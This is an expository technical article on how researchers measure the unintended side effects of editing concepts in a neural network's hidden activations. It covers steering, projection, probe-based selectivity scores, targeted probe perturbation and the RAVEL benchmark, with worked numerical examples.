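# Measuring the side effects of concept edits in a neural network's hidden layers

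## What a hidden-layer concept edit is, and how it can change other outputs

A hidden-layer concept edit changes a neural network's internal activations while it processes an input, so that one human-named concept takes a chosen value. The concept might be the wing colour of a bird in a photograph, a finding in a chest X-ray, or the honesty of a chatbot's answer. The network's weights do not change. People make these edits to correct a network that has misread an image, or to push a language model towards a behaviour they want. They also make them as experiments, because if changing a concept inside the network changes the prediction, the network was presumably using that concept.

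A concept edit goes wrong if it also changes things it should have left alone. A doctor who corrects a classifier's reading of one finding in an X-ray does not want its reading of another finding to change, and an experimenter who sees a prediction change needs to know that the intended concept, called the *target concept*, changed it. Any reading, prediction or behaviour that the edit should leave alone is a *non-target output*, and any change in one is a *side effect* (*collateral damage*, if it makes the model worse or nobody wanted it). Researchers have studied at length whether edits change their targets, but have paid much less attention to non-target outputs, as Goyal and Daumé (2026) point out for language models in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*.

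### Activations, concepts and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes another list to the next layer. The lists between the input and the final output are the network's hidden activations. The list at one layer is a hidden state, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The hidden states in the *MANCE* experiments (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) had between 768 and 5,376 dimensions.

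None of those numbers is labelled "wing colour", so researchers train a *concept probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns this sum, called the logit, into a reading between 0 and 1, with a logit of zero giving 0.5. The weights also give the direction in activation space in which the reading rises fastest. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) found such directions with only 50 pairs of images per concept. They fitted a linear boundary between images with the concept and images without it, then took the vector perpendicular to that boundary.

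An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the later layers use it. One reason to edit activations is to test whether they do.

### The edit recipe

In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction passes through a layer whose units represent named concepts, so a user who disagrees with a concept's value can overwrite it. Ordinary networks have no such layer. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for editing concepts in ordinary networks that needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

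The procedure begins by splitting the network at some layer. The lower part turns the input $x$ into a hidden state $h$, and the upper part, $g$, turns $h$ into a prediction. Next comes a probe $q$, which the researchers train on the labelled validation set to predict all the concepts from $h$ at once. The user then supplies the concept values $c'$ that the hidden state ought to have. Ideally one would now look for the hidden state closest to $h$ at which the probe outputs exactly $c'$. Laguna and colleagues solve a softer version of that problem:

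$$h' = \arg\min_{\tilde h}\ \lambda\, L\big(q(\tilde h),\, c'\big) + d\big(h, \tilde h\big)$$

Here $L$ is the probe's loss, which is small when the probe's output agrees with $c'$, and $d$ is the distance from the old activations, Euclidean in the main experiments. The search starts at $h$ and follows the gradient downhill. Finally the upper part of the network runs on $h'$ in place of $h$, and out comes an updated prediction $g(h')$. In the study's illustration, a classifier has mistaken a grizzly bear for an otter, and editing a handful of concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" flips the label to the right animal. (The same procedure will just as happily turn a correctly identified grizzly into a polar bear. It has no way to check that the user's values are true.)

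The number $\lambda$ is the edit strength. A larger $\lambda$ brings the probe's output closer to $c'$ but moves the hidden state further. Laguna and colleagues used 0.8 throughout without tuning it, and found that larger values made edits more effective. They also plotted hidden states before and after editing on synthetic data, along the two directions of greatest variation. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the edited states mostly stayed among the unedited ones, but at 0.4, half the default, many lay visibly outside the range the upper layers normally receive.

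The list $c'$ has an entry for every concept the probe predicts. The study's editing strategies replace only some of these entries and leave the rest at the values the probe originally predicted, so the loss also penalises changes in concepts the user did not edit. This penalty discourages side effects but does not rule them out, and it covers only concepts for which somebody has collected labels.

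### Steering and projection

In language models the most common edit is simpler. *Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the activations, scaled by a multiplier $\alpha$ that plays the part of edit strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes $v$ from a single pair of prompts, one expressing the wanted property, such as love, and the other its opposite. It subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, which matched the behaviour in one prompt and its opposite in the other. The researchers then added the averaged vector at every position after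 the user's prompt. Human readers and a GPT-4 grader both judged the text to be worse at higher multipliers, so the researchers restricted the range. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of such methods that a probe's weight vector can also serve as the steering direction.

The other common edit is to *project a direction out*, that is, to subtract whatever part of the hidden state lies along it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula:

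$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Projection sets the concept's component to zero instead of pushing it up or down. One projection is often not enough, because a newly trained probe may detect the concept along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection, which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes, trains a classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats until no linear classifier can detect the concept. *LEACE* (2023) reaches the same result in one step. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers fail exactly when every class has the same average activation vector, and it makes the smallest change that equalizes those averages.

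The method of Laguna and colleagues computes a new edit for each input, so an edit made for one patient's X-ray cannot alter the prediction for the next patient. A steering vector or a projection is usually computed once from a training set and then applied to every input the model processes while it is switched on, so it can alter the output for any of those inputs.

### How a side effect arises

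Suppose a hidden state has only two activations, $h = (-1, 1)$, and two concepts each have a probe with no constant term. The target concept's probe has weights $(1, 0)$, so its logit is $-1$. The second concept's probe has weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, so its logit is $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2$, a reading of 0.55. The goal is to raise the target logit to $+1$.

The shortest edit moves two units along the target probe's weight vector, to $(1, 1)$. This brings the target to its intended value, but it also raises the second probe's logit to $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ and its reading from 0.55 to 0.80. This side effect occurs because the two weight vectors overlap. Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so each unit of movement along the target direction adds 0.6 to the second logit. The second reading would have stayed the same only if the vectors were at right angles.

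Steering along $(1, 0)$ with a multiplier of 2 produces the same edit, and a multiplier of 4 raises the second reading to 0.93. Projecting out the target direction gives $(0, 1)$ and a second reading of 0.69. The same mechanism changes the second reading in both kinds of edit.

The edit can hold the second reading fixed by satisfying two equations instead of one, $h'_1 = 1$ and $0.6h'_1 + 0.8h'_2 = 0.2$. The solution is $(1, -0.5)$. The second reading stays at 0.55, but the hidden state moves $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ units instead of 2. For unit-length weight vectors with dot product $\rho$, this constraint multiplies the distance by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 at $\rho = 0.6$ and about 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$.

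Existing methods use the same geometry. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested learns a target direction and a "control" direction, then makes the target direction orthogonal to the control direction before editing. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes an erasure procedure that leaves the projections on all unerased concepts unchanged.

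However, protecting one concept can change the reading of another. For example, the shortest edit leaves the reading of a third probe, with weights $(0, 1)$, unchanged at 0.73, but the edit that protects the second concept lowers it to 0.38. In two dimensions there is no room to protect both concepts, but there is far more room with hundreds of dimensions and a few dozen concepts. Even then, researchers can only protect the concepts they have thought of, and Avitan and colleagues stress that the others are usually unknown in practice.

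Overlapping directions are common in real networks because concepts that occur together in the training data tend to get similar directions. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted concept directions on a dataset of celebrity photographs. When they added the "necktie" direction inside an image generator, the faces acquired moustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties. They then tested edits in a classifier for blond hair. They stamped a timestamp on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others, so that the network would learn to rely on it, and added a white box that appeared far more often with the timestamp than without it. Suppressing the original timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on test images with the timestamp but markedly reduced it on clean images. After they trained the concept directions to be orthogonal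 to one another, the same kind of edit did well on both sets. However, some concepts' directions then separated their examples less well.

Besides correlated data, side effects can arise because networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions, which forces the concepts' directions to overlap (superposition). Avitan and colleagues also argue that natural hidden states occupy a thin, curved region of the activation space, so an edit that leaves this region can corrupt other information. If they are right, the extra half unit in the example adds a separate risk.

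### Efficacy, specificity and intervenability

*Efficacy* is how well an edit changes the target concept as intended. *Specificity*, also called locality, surgicality or selectivity, is how well it leaves everything else unchanged. An edit that does nothing has perfect specificity and no efficacy, so neither number means much without the other. Increasing efficacy can also reduce specificity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may cause more unintended changes, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the target concept.

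It can also be hard to tell whether an edit worked. After an erasure, the concept may still affect the network's decision even though a linear probe can no longer detect it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains that the concept's influence can remain in nonlinear patterns or in other units.

Laguna and colleagues score their edits with a third quantity, *intervenability*. It is the average fall in the task loss when the edit is applied:

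$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L_y(g(h), y) - L_y(g(h'), y)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the true label, $L_y$ is the loss on the task the network was built for, and the average runs over inputs and over the edited concept values. A positive number means that edits help. For a doctor working with a classifier this is a sensible thing to want. As a measure of side effects it is close to useless, because it goes up whenever the prediction improves, for whatever reason. Say an edit raises the probability of the correct class from 0.4 to 0.7. The cross-entropy loss falls by 0.56 whether the upper layers responded to the target concept or to some other concept that moved with it. If the same edit lowers the correct class from 0.9 to 0.7 on a second input, the average over the two is still a gain of about 0.15, and the harm has vanished into it.

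Conversely, a perfectly specific edit can score zero if the network never used the concept for its task. Laguna and colleagues say that a good network should not rely on concepts that do not help predict the label. Their unmodified chest X-ray classifiers did not benefit from edits, perhaps for a similar reason. To isolate a side effect, one has to choose a non-target output in advance, measure it with and without the edit, and take the difference, as Goyal and Daumé do in their tests.

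### Where evaluators look

Researchers differ in which non-target outputs they check. Some check other concepts in the edited input, such as whether changing the wing colour in a photograph also changes the beak shape. Others leave the edit switched on for inputs where the concept is irrelevant, such as a photograph of a truck, and check whether the outputs change. A third group tests the model on different tasks. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, gave their steered models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

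Finding no side effect in one of these places does not guarantee that there is none in another. In the two-probe example, the second concept's reading rises to 0.80, but the prediction changes only if the later layers use that direction. An edit can also leave every probed concept unchanged and still disrupt a task that depends on something nobody probed.

There are four views of what an edit must preserve to count as specific. The first, set out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), is that other concepts should stay readable in the hidden state, with the same values as before. The second requires the model's answers about other attributes of the same subject to stay the same. The third requires predictions on unrelated inputs to barely change, including the probabilities of answers the model did not choose. The fourth allows changes inside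 the network as long as accuracy on other tasks holds.

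## First view: other concepts should stay readable in the hidden state

A concept edit changes the hidden state first, so the hidden state is the most direct place to look for side effects. On this view, an edit is specific if probes for the other concepts give the same readings before and after it.

The main argument for checking the hidden state is that later layers can hide or amplify a change before it reaches the output. If those layers give a non-target concept little weight for a particular input, an edit can shift the probe's reading of that concept without changing the prediction. Testing only the outputs would miss this, although the same shift might flip the prediction for another input. A tiny shift can also flip a prediction that was already close to the boundary. Probes also identify which concept moved, which can't be determined from a changed prediction because it would look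 the same whether the edit had worked as intended or had accidentally altered a neighbouring concept.

The method's requirements are also fairly modest, since it needs labelled examples of each concept but not matched pairs of inputs that differ only in one concept. However, it cannot show whether the model uses the information that a probe can read.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

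Canby and colleagues turned this view into three scores, all of which depend on *validation probes*. They train these probes separately from the ones used to make the edits, and on different data, because an edit that follows a probe's gradient will produce the intended prediction from that probe almost by construction, whether or not it has changed the concept.

A validation probe returns a probability for each value of its concept. If the hidden state clearly encodes a singular noun, the probe for number should put nearly all its probability on "singular". If the state contains no information about number, the probe should give both values the same probability.

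*Completeness* is the framework's measure of efficacy. It compares the target probe's output after the edit, $\hat P$, with the output that a perfect edit would produce, $P^*$:

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a concept with two values, it is the difference between the two readings. If the edit is meant to set the concept to a new value, $P^*$ puts probability 1 on that value. If it is meant to erase the concept, $P^*$ is uniform over the concept's $k$ values, and a factor of $k/(k-1)$ in front of $\delta$ scales the score to range from 0 to 1.

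*Selectivity* compares a non-target probe's output after the edit, $\hat P_j$, with its output before, $P_j$:

$$s_j = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat P_j, P_j), \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P_j,\ \max P_j\big)$$

The constant $m$ is the furthest that the reading could have moved. It is 0.55 for a reading of 0.55 and 0.95 for a reading of 0.95, since each would move furthest by falling to zero. Dividing by $m$ gives a selectivity of 0 to an edit that moved the reading as far as possible. It also makes the same shift lower the selectivity more when the original reading was closer to one half. A change of 0.25 lowers the selectivity by 0.45 if the reading started at 0.55, but by only 0.26 if it started at 0.95.

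*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$, which stays close to the lower score when they differ widely.

The two-probe example shows how the scores behave, using its own probes in place of validation probes. The original state is $(-1, 1)$, and the goal is to switch the target concept on.

| Edit | New state | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1) | 0.27 | 1 | 0.42 |
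| Shortest edit | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Same direction, twice the strength | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Edit that protects the second concept | (1, −0.5) | 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 |

The shortest edit raises the target reading to 0.73, which is 0.27 short of the goal, so its completeness is 0.73. It moves the second reading by 0.252 out of a possible 0.55, so its selectivity is $1 - 0.252/0.55 = 0.54$. Doubling the strength brings the target reading closer to its goal but lowers selectivity so much that reliability is barely above the score for doing nothing. The protected edit has the same completeness as the shortest one and no side effect on the second concept.

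That result depends on which concepts are measured, though. With several non-target concepts, selectivity is the average over all of them. The example also had a third probe, with weights $(0, 1)$, whose reading stayed at 0.73 under the shortest edit and fell to 0.38 under the protected one. Including this probe in the average moves the protected edit from clearly ahead to slightly behind, with a selectivity of 0.76 against 0.77 for the shortest edit and a reliability of 0.74 against 0.75.

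### Six ways to edit grammatical number in BERT

Canby and colleagues tried the scores on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, using a subject-verb agreement task. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". The target concept was the number of the subject, singular or plural. The non-target concept was the number of the noun just before the blank, in sentences where that noun was not the subject.

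The sentences came from a collection of over a million from Wikipedia. The researchers used 40% of them to train validation probes, 40% to train the probes that make the edits, and the remaining 20% as a test set. The two concepts are correlated in ordinary English. By the study's counts, the noun before the blank was plural in roughly 14% of the relevant test sentences with a singular subject and roughly 29% of those with a plural subject. For the validation probes, the researchers dropped sentences until the two numbers were independent. They kept the correlation for the editing probes because people who make edits in practice cannot always remove it. In BERT's last layer, the validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4%.

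The six methods fall into two groups. The first group, INLP and RLACE, erases the concept. INLP is the iterative nullspace projection described earlier. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal makes even the best linear classifier predict the concept as poorly as possible.

The other four methods set the concept to the opposite value. AlterRep uses the classifiers that INLP has trained and pushes the hidden state to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack began as adversarial attacks, which are methods for fooling a classifier with small changes to its input. Here the classifier is a nonlinear probe and the input is the hidden state. FGSM moves every activation by a fixed amount in the direction that brings the probe's prediction closer to the new value, PGD takes 40 smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. All three keep each activation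 within a set distance of its original value.

The table gives the last-layer scores, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
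| PGD | sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep does much better than the three attacks in this layer. It changes the target more completely, scoring 1.00 against their 0.73 to 0.89, and disturbs the other noun's number far less. For every method, raising the strength far enough lowered selectivity, and reliability then levelled off or fell.

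No single method was reliable in every layer. The attacks were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The best result in any layer came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4, so they must have scored higher there than AlterRep's 0.83. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its early layers and increasingly linearly in later ones. Where a linear edit is enough, the extra power of a nonlinear edit would mostly damage other concepts.

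INLP and RLACE had the lowest reliability in nearly every layer, but the scoring may be partly responsible. The subject of an English sentence is always either singular or plural, so the validation probes never saw a state like the ones that erasure produces. Canby and colleagues think this probably explains the low completeness. Base rates could also contribute. The subject was singular in 69.8% of the test sentences, and a probe that fell back on that figure when it found no information would give a perfect erasure a completeness of only $1 - 2 \times 0.198 = 0.60$. INLP's completeness of 0.33 is well below that, so base rates can't be the whole explanation.

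The scores also depend on the kind of validation probe. The figures in the table come from small nonlinear networks, the most accurate probes available. With linear probes, INLP, RLACE and AlterRep all looked less selective, and INLP and RLACE also looked more complete, but the ranking of the methods within each layer hardly changed. This is a good reason to trust the ranking more than the scores, and not to compare selectivity scores across studies.

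To test whether the scores were related to behaviour, Canby and colleagues passed the edited last-layer states to BERT's output. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep reduced this to almost zero, as it should if BERT relies on the subject's number. More reliable edits generally lowered accuracy more, which the researchers take as support for the framework. This trend supports completeness much better than selectivity. It came largely from completeness, and the attacks could lower accuracy as much as AlterRep only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where their selectivity was much lower.

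The experiment covers only one model, one target concept and one non-target concept, which was absent from 83% of the sentences. It also tests each edited state at the layer where the edit was made. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes earlier work in which new probes could often still find a concept in a later layer after INLP had removed it from an earlier one. Results measured at the edited layer may therefore not hold in later layers.

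*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses a coarser measure on several grammatical concepts, including tense. The model translates each sentence twice, with and without an edit to one concept. Both translations then go back through the unedited model, where probes predict their grammatical properties. Selectivity is the share of pairs in which no other concept's probe changed its prediction, and the edits were generally selective by this measure. This test is easier to pass than that of Canby and colleagues. A probe's prediction stays the same when its reading rises from 0.55 to 0.80, so an edit that scores 0.54 under their formula would count as perfectly selective here. Because the probes are applied to finished translations rather than the edited hidden state, the measure also lacks some of the directness that makes this view appealing.

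### Targeted probe perturbation

Independent validation data require each sentence to be labeled for both concepts. A related measure, *targeted probe perturbation*, needs only texts sorted into classes, such as biographies sorted by profession. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. One way to test this is to remove the features for one class. If the hope is correct, the probe for that class should fail and the probes for the other classes should work as before.

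The test begins with a linear probe for every class. For the target class, it then ranks the features by how much each contributes to that class's probe. The ranking multiplies two things: how well the feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights, and how much more active the feature is on texts from the class than on other texts. The evaluator removes the top $N$ features from the hidden state and measures every probe's accuracy again. Write $D_j$ for the fall in the accuracy of the probe for class $j$. The score for target class $t$ is the target probe's fall minus the average fall of the others,

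$$\text{TPP}(t) = D_t - \operatorname{mean}_{j \neq t} D_j,$$

averaged over all the classes in turn.

Karvonen and colleagues checked that the measure behaved sensibly on autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. It separated two newer autoencoder designs from the standard one, and on average it rose during training. They recommend it only as one piece of evidence among several, partly because nobody knows how to choose some of its settings, such as the number of features to remove.

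This score has a more basic weakness as a measure of side effects, because it keeps only the difference between the target probe's drop in accuracy and the other probes' average drop. Suppose one edit lowers the target probe's accuracy by 0.35 and the others' by 0.05 on average, and a second edit lowers them by 0.45 and 0.15. Both edits score 0.30, but the second did three times as much collateral damage. To judge specificity, readers need to see the two drops separately.

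Subtraction also favours larger edits. If an edit causes a target drop of 0.20 and a collateral drop of 0.05, doubling both raises the score from 0.15 to 0.30, although the ratio between them stays the same. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) made this criticism in *The Signs Were Always There*, where they compared a sparse autoencoder with their own method, which represents a concept by the pattern of plus and minus signs across activations. They rescaled the edits so that both methods removed the same fraction of the hidden state. The autoencoder then scored higher when the edit removed one or two features, the methods scored about the same at 5, 10 and 20, and the sign patterns scored slightly higher at 50. All the scores were tiny, between 0 and 0.044, because the edits removed at most 2.4% of the state.

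The number of features removed can matter even more than that comparison suggests. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on image embeddings with 20, 200 and 600 features removed per class. Its autoencoder is trained with class labels, and the shuffled control is the same autoencoder trained on randomly permuted labels. "BatchTopK" and "Standard" are existing designs trained without labels.

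| Autoencoder | 20 features | 200 features | 600 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled control | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |
| BatchTopK | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| Standard | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |

Of all the autoencoders Stępień and colleagues tested, the one trained on meaningless labels scored best at 20 features but close to the bottom at 600. They explain that some designs concentrate a class in a few features and others spread it over many, so removing a fixed number of features takes most of the class out of one design and very little out of another. When the number is too large for a design, the edit presumably also removes features that other classes depend on. BatchTopK's fall from 0.450 to 0.051 also shows that larger edits do not improve the score indefinitely. Once the target probe has little accuracy left to lose, removing more features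 can only reduce the accuracy of the other probes.

Their remedy is to turn each feature down by an amount that depends on how active it is and how informative it is about the target class, instead of deleting a fixed number of features. All three versions of ClasSAE score highest on this variant, between 0.462 and 0.475, though JumpReLU, another existing design, is close behind at 0.453. But the graded edit still depends on an arbitrary setting, a strength multiplier that the researchers raised from its default of 1 to 5. Reporting both drops over a range of edit sizes would be more informative.

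### When a probe reads more than its own concept

All these scores rely on the assumption that a probe for a concept detects only that concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions.

Researchers already knew that a probe will draw on a correlated concept if doing so makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues show that a probe may do this even when there is no accuracy to gain. They assume that the hidden state stores the concept in its own separate activations, and that these activations alone are enough to classify every training example correctly. Under these assumptions, ordinary training can still give weight to activations that belong to something else.

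A small example shows why. Suppose the first activation encodes the gender of the person in a biography and the second encodes their profession. The training set for a gender probe has four points. Two are typical of the data, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, where gender and profession agree. The other two, $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, go against the correlation but encode gender very strongly. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ uses only the gender activation and classifies all four points correctly, with the closest points at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe with weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ also classifies all four correctly, but every point is at a distance of 1.41 from its boundary.

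Training on separable data tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Kumar and colleagues prove their result for classifiers that maximize the margin directly, and note that logistic regression approaches the same solution if it runs long enough. So training produces the second probe, which gives profession as much weight as gender. A trained probe will rely on another concept whenever that concept helps separate the examples closest to the boundary.

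Even the first edit based on such a probe has side effects. Projecting out the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ sends a biography at $(3, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. Some of the gender information remains, and the profession has reversed. A classifier that used only profession before the edit would now give different outputs for people who differ only in gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the hidden state to zero. They confirmed the pattern on four datasets. The more strongly the concept was correlated with the network's main task, the more task information INLP removed, until the network did no better than chance.

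A validation probe can have the same flaw, which can make the selectivity scores misleading. Suppose that, in the example of editing $(-1, 1)$, the network stores the second concept in the second activation alone, and the probe with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ picked up the first activation from correlated training data. The shortest edit leaves the second activation at 1, so it did no damage to the second concept, and its selectivity of 0.54 wrongly indicates that it did. The protected edit changed the concept by moving the second activation from 1 to −0.5, yet it gets the higher score, a perfect selectivity of 1.

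The standard reply is to train validation probes on data in which the concepts are independent, as Canby and colleagues did. In the biography example, this takes only two more training points, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, where gender and profession disagree and gender is no stronger than usual. With these points added, the probe with the widest margin has weights $(1, 0)$, so it no longer uses profession.

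Canby and colleagues also argue that the critics had tested only linear methods that erase concepts, and that the most serious problems are specific to those methods. Their table supports this for completeness, where INLP and RLACE scored lowest, but not for selectivity, where those two scored highest and the attacks that set a new value did the most damage to other concepts. INLP and RLACE could easily be selective, though, because neither changed the target reading very much.

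Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested how well independent training data work on two language models from 2024, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. He trained many linear probes on the models' hidden states. He then rewrote the input text, rather than editing the activations, so that only a correlated attribute changed, and recorded how far each probe's score moved. A shift of 1 would mean that the rewrite moved the score as much as changing the target concept itself.

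When concepts were strongly correlated in the training data, probes with statistically indistinguishable accuracy behaved very differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only a restaurant review's comments on the food moved the most accurate probes for the reviewer's opinion of the service by 0.54 to 0.83. Changing the person's gender in short biographies moved equally accurate probes for distinguishing surgeons from nurses by 0.09 to 0.42. High accuracy on held-out data is therefore no evidence that a validation probe responds only to its intended concept.

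Most of the shift came from the training data. Klein trained probes for negative product reviews on samples in which first-person words such as "I" and "my" were correlated with negative opinions, and the probes learned this correlation, which is absent from ordinary reviews. When he made the attributes independent in training, the average shift fell to 0.08 or less in either direction for the biographies and both sets of product reviews.

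Independent training data helped less with the restaurant reviews. Rewriting the food comments still moved the best service probes in Qwen2.5-7B by between 0.02 and 0.28 on average. These averages understate the shifts in individual reviews, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The typical size of the shift in a single review was about 0.25, compared with 0.06 when Klein swapped neutral words for synonyms. In these models, the directions for opinions of the service and of the food are close together, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, and rebalancing the training set does not separate them.

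Klein tested only linear probes, so the nonlinear validation probes that Canby and colleagues preferred may do better or worse. Balancing also requires labels for both concepts, and somebody has to suspect the correlation first. For an evaluator who cannot balance the data, he suggests the easier safeguard of choosing the probe that does best on examples where the target and the correlated attribute disagree, instead of the one with the highest overall accuracy. This method still needs labels for the suspected attribute, but it reduced the average shift in every setting where the usual choice had been sensitive to that attribute, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

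## Second view: the model's answers about other attributes should stay the same

On the second view, an edit is specific if the model gives the same answers as before to questions about the subject's other attributes. People who use a language model see only its answers, so an edit that shifts a probe's reading without changing any answer does not harm them.

This test also addresses whether the model uses the information that probes read, which probes alone can't show. If an answer changes, something in the edited activations affected it. The test doesn't depend on a probe, which may have learned to rely on a correlated concept, because the model's own later layers turn the edited activations into an answer.

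The price is coverage. Evaluators learn only about the questions they ask, and only where the unedited model knew the answer.

### Giving Paris the continent of Tokyo

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark around this test. It uses *interchange interventions*, which replace part of one input's hidden state with the same part of another input's hidden state.

Suppose researchers have a candidate for the "continent" feature, a set of directions in activation space. They run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the hidden state at the last token of the city's name. Then they run it on "Paris is in the continent of", stop at the same layer and the last token of "Paris", and make the swap:

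$$h' = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The rows of $W$ are the feature's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so $W^\top W$ keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies along them. The edited state has Tokyo's values along those directions and Paris's values everywhere else. If the model outputs "Asia", the feature contains information about the continent. The researchers then make the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The output should still be "French". If it is "Japanese", the feature also contains information about the language.

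Unlike steering, this edit needs no multiplier, because the new values come from a real input. (The combination of Tokyo's part with the rest of Paris may still be one that no real input produces.)

Three scores summarize the results. Write $E$ for the original entity, $E'$ for the one that supplies the new values, and $A_E$ for the true value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. *Cause* is the benchmark's measure of efficacy, the share of questions about the target attribute that get the other entity's answer:

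$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\text{answer about } A = A_{E'}\big]$$

*Iso*, short for isolation, measures specificity. It is the share of questions about another attribute that still get the original entity's answer, averaged over all the other attributes:

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \operatorname{mean}_{B \neq A}\ \Pr\big[\text{answer about } B = B_E\big]$$

*Disentangle* is the plain average of Cause and Iso. Unlike the harmonic mean in the probe-based reliability score, a plain average lets a high score on one make up for a very low score on the other.

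### What the methods scored

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It has at least 500 entities of each type, with four to six attributes per type. The attributes for cities are country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers. They kept the 2,800 entities and the question templates that the model handled best, so that before any edit it answered 94% to 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the type. Without this filter, the model might have already been getting a question wrong before the edit. They tested each method once on entities that were not in its training, and once on familiar entities with new question wordings.

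The methods differ in how they find the feature. PCA takes the directions along which hidden states vary most, and a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from Wikipedia sentences. In both cases, a classifier then selects the directions that predict the attribute. RLAP takes its directions from RLACE, one of the two erasure methods that Canby and colleagues tried on BERT.

DBM and DAS learn a feature by repeatedly making a swap, comparing the model's answer with the one the swap should produce, and adjusting the feature to bring the two closer. DBM selects individual activations, while DAS can use any direction. Their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also penalize changes in the model's answers about other attributes during training.

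The table gives percentages. The two columns for all types show Disentangle, and the two for cities show its components on new cities.

| Method | All types, new entities | All types, new wordings | Cities, Cause | Cities, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
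| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

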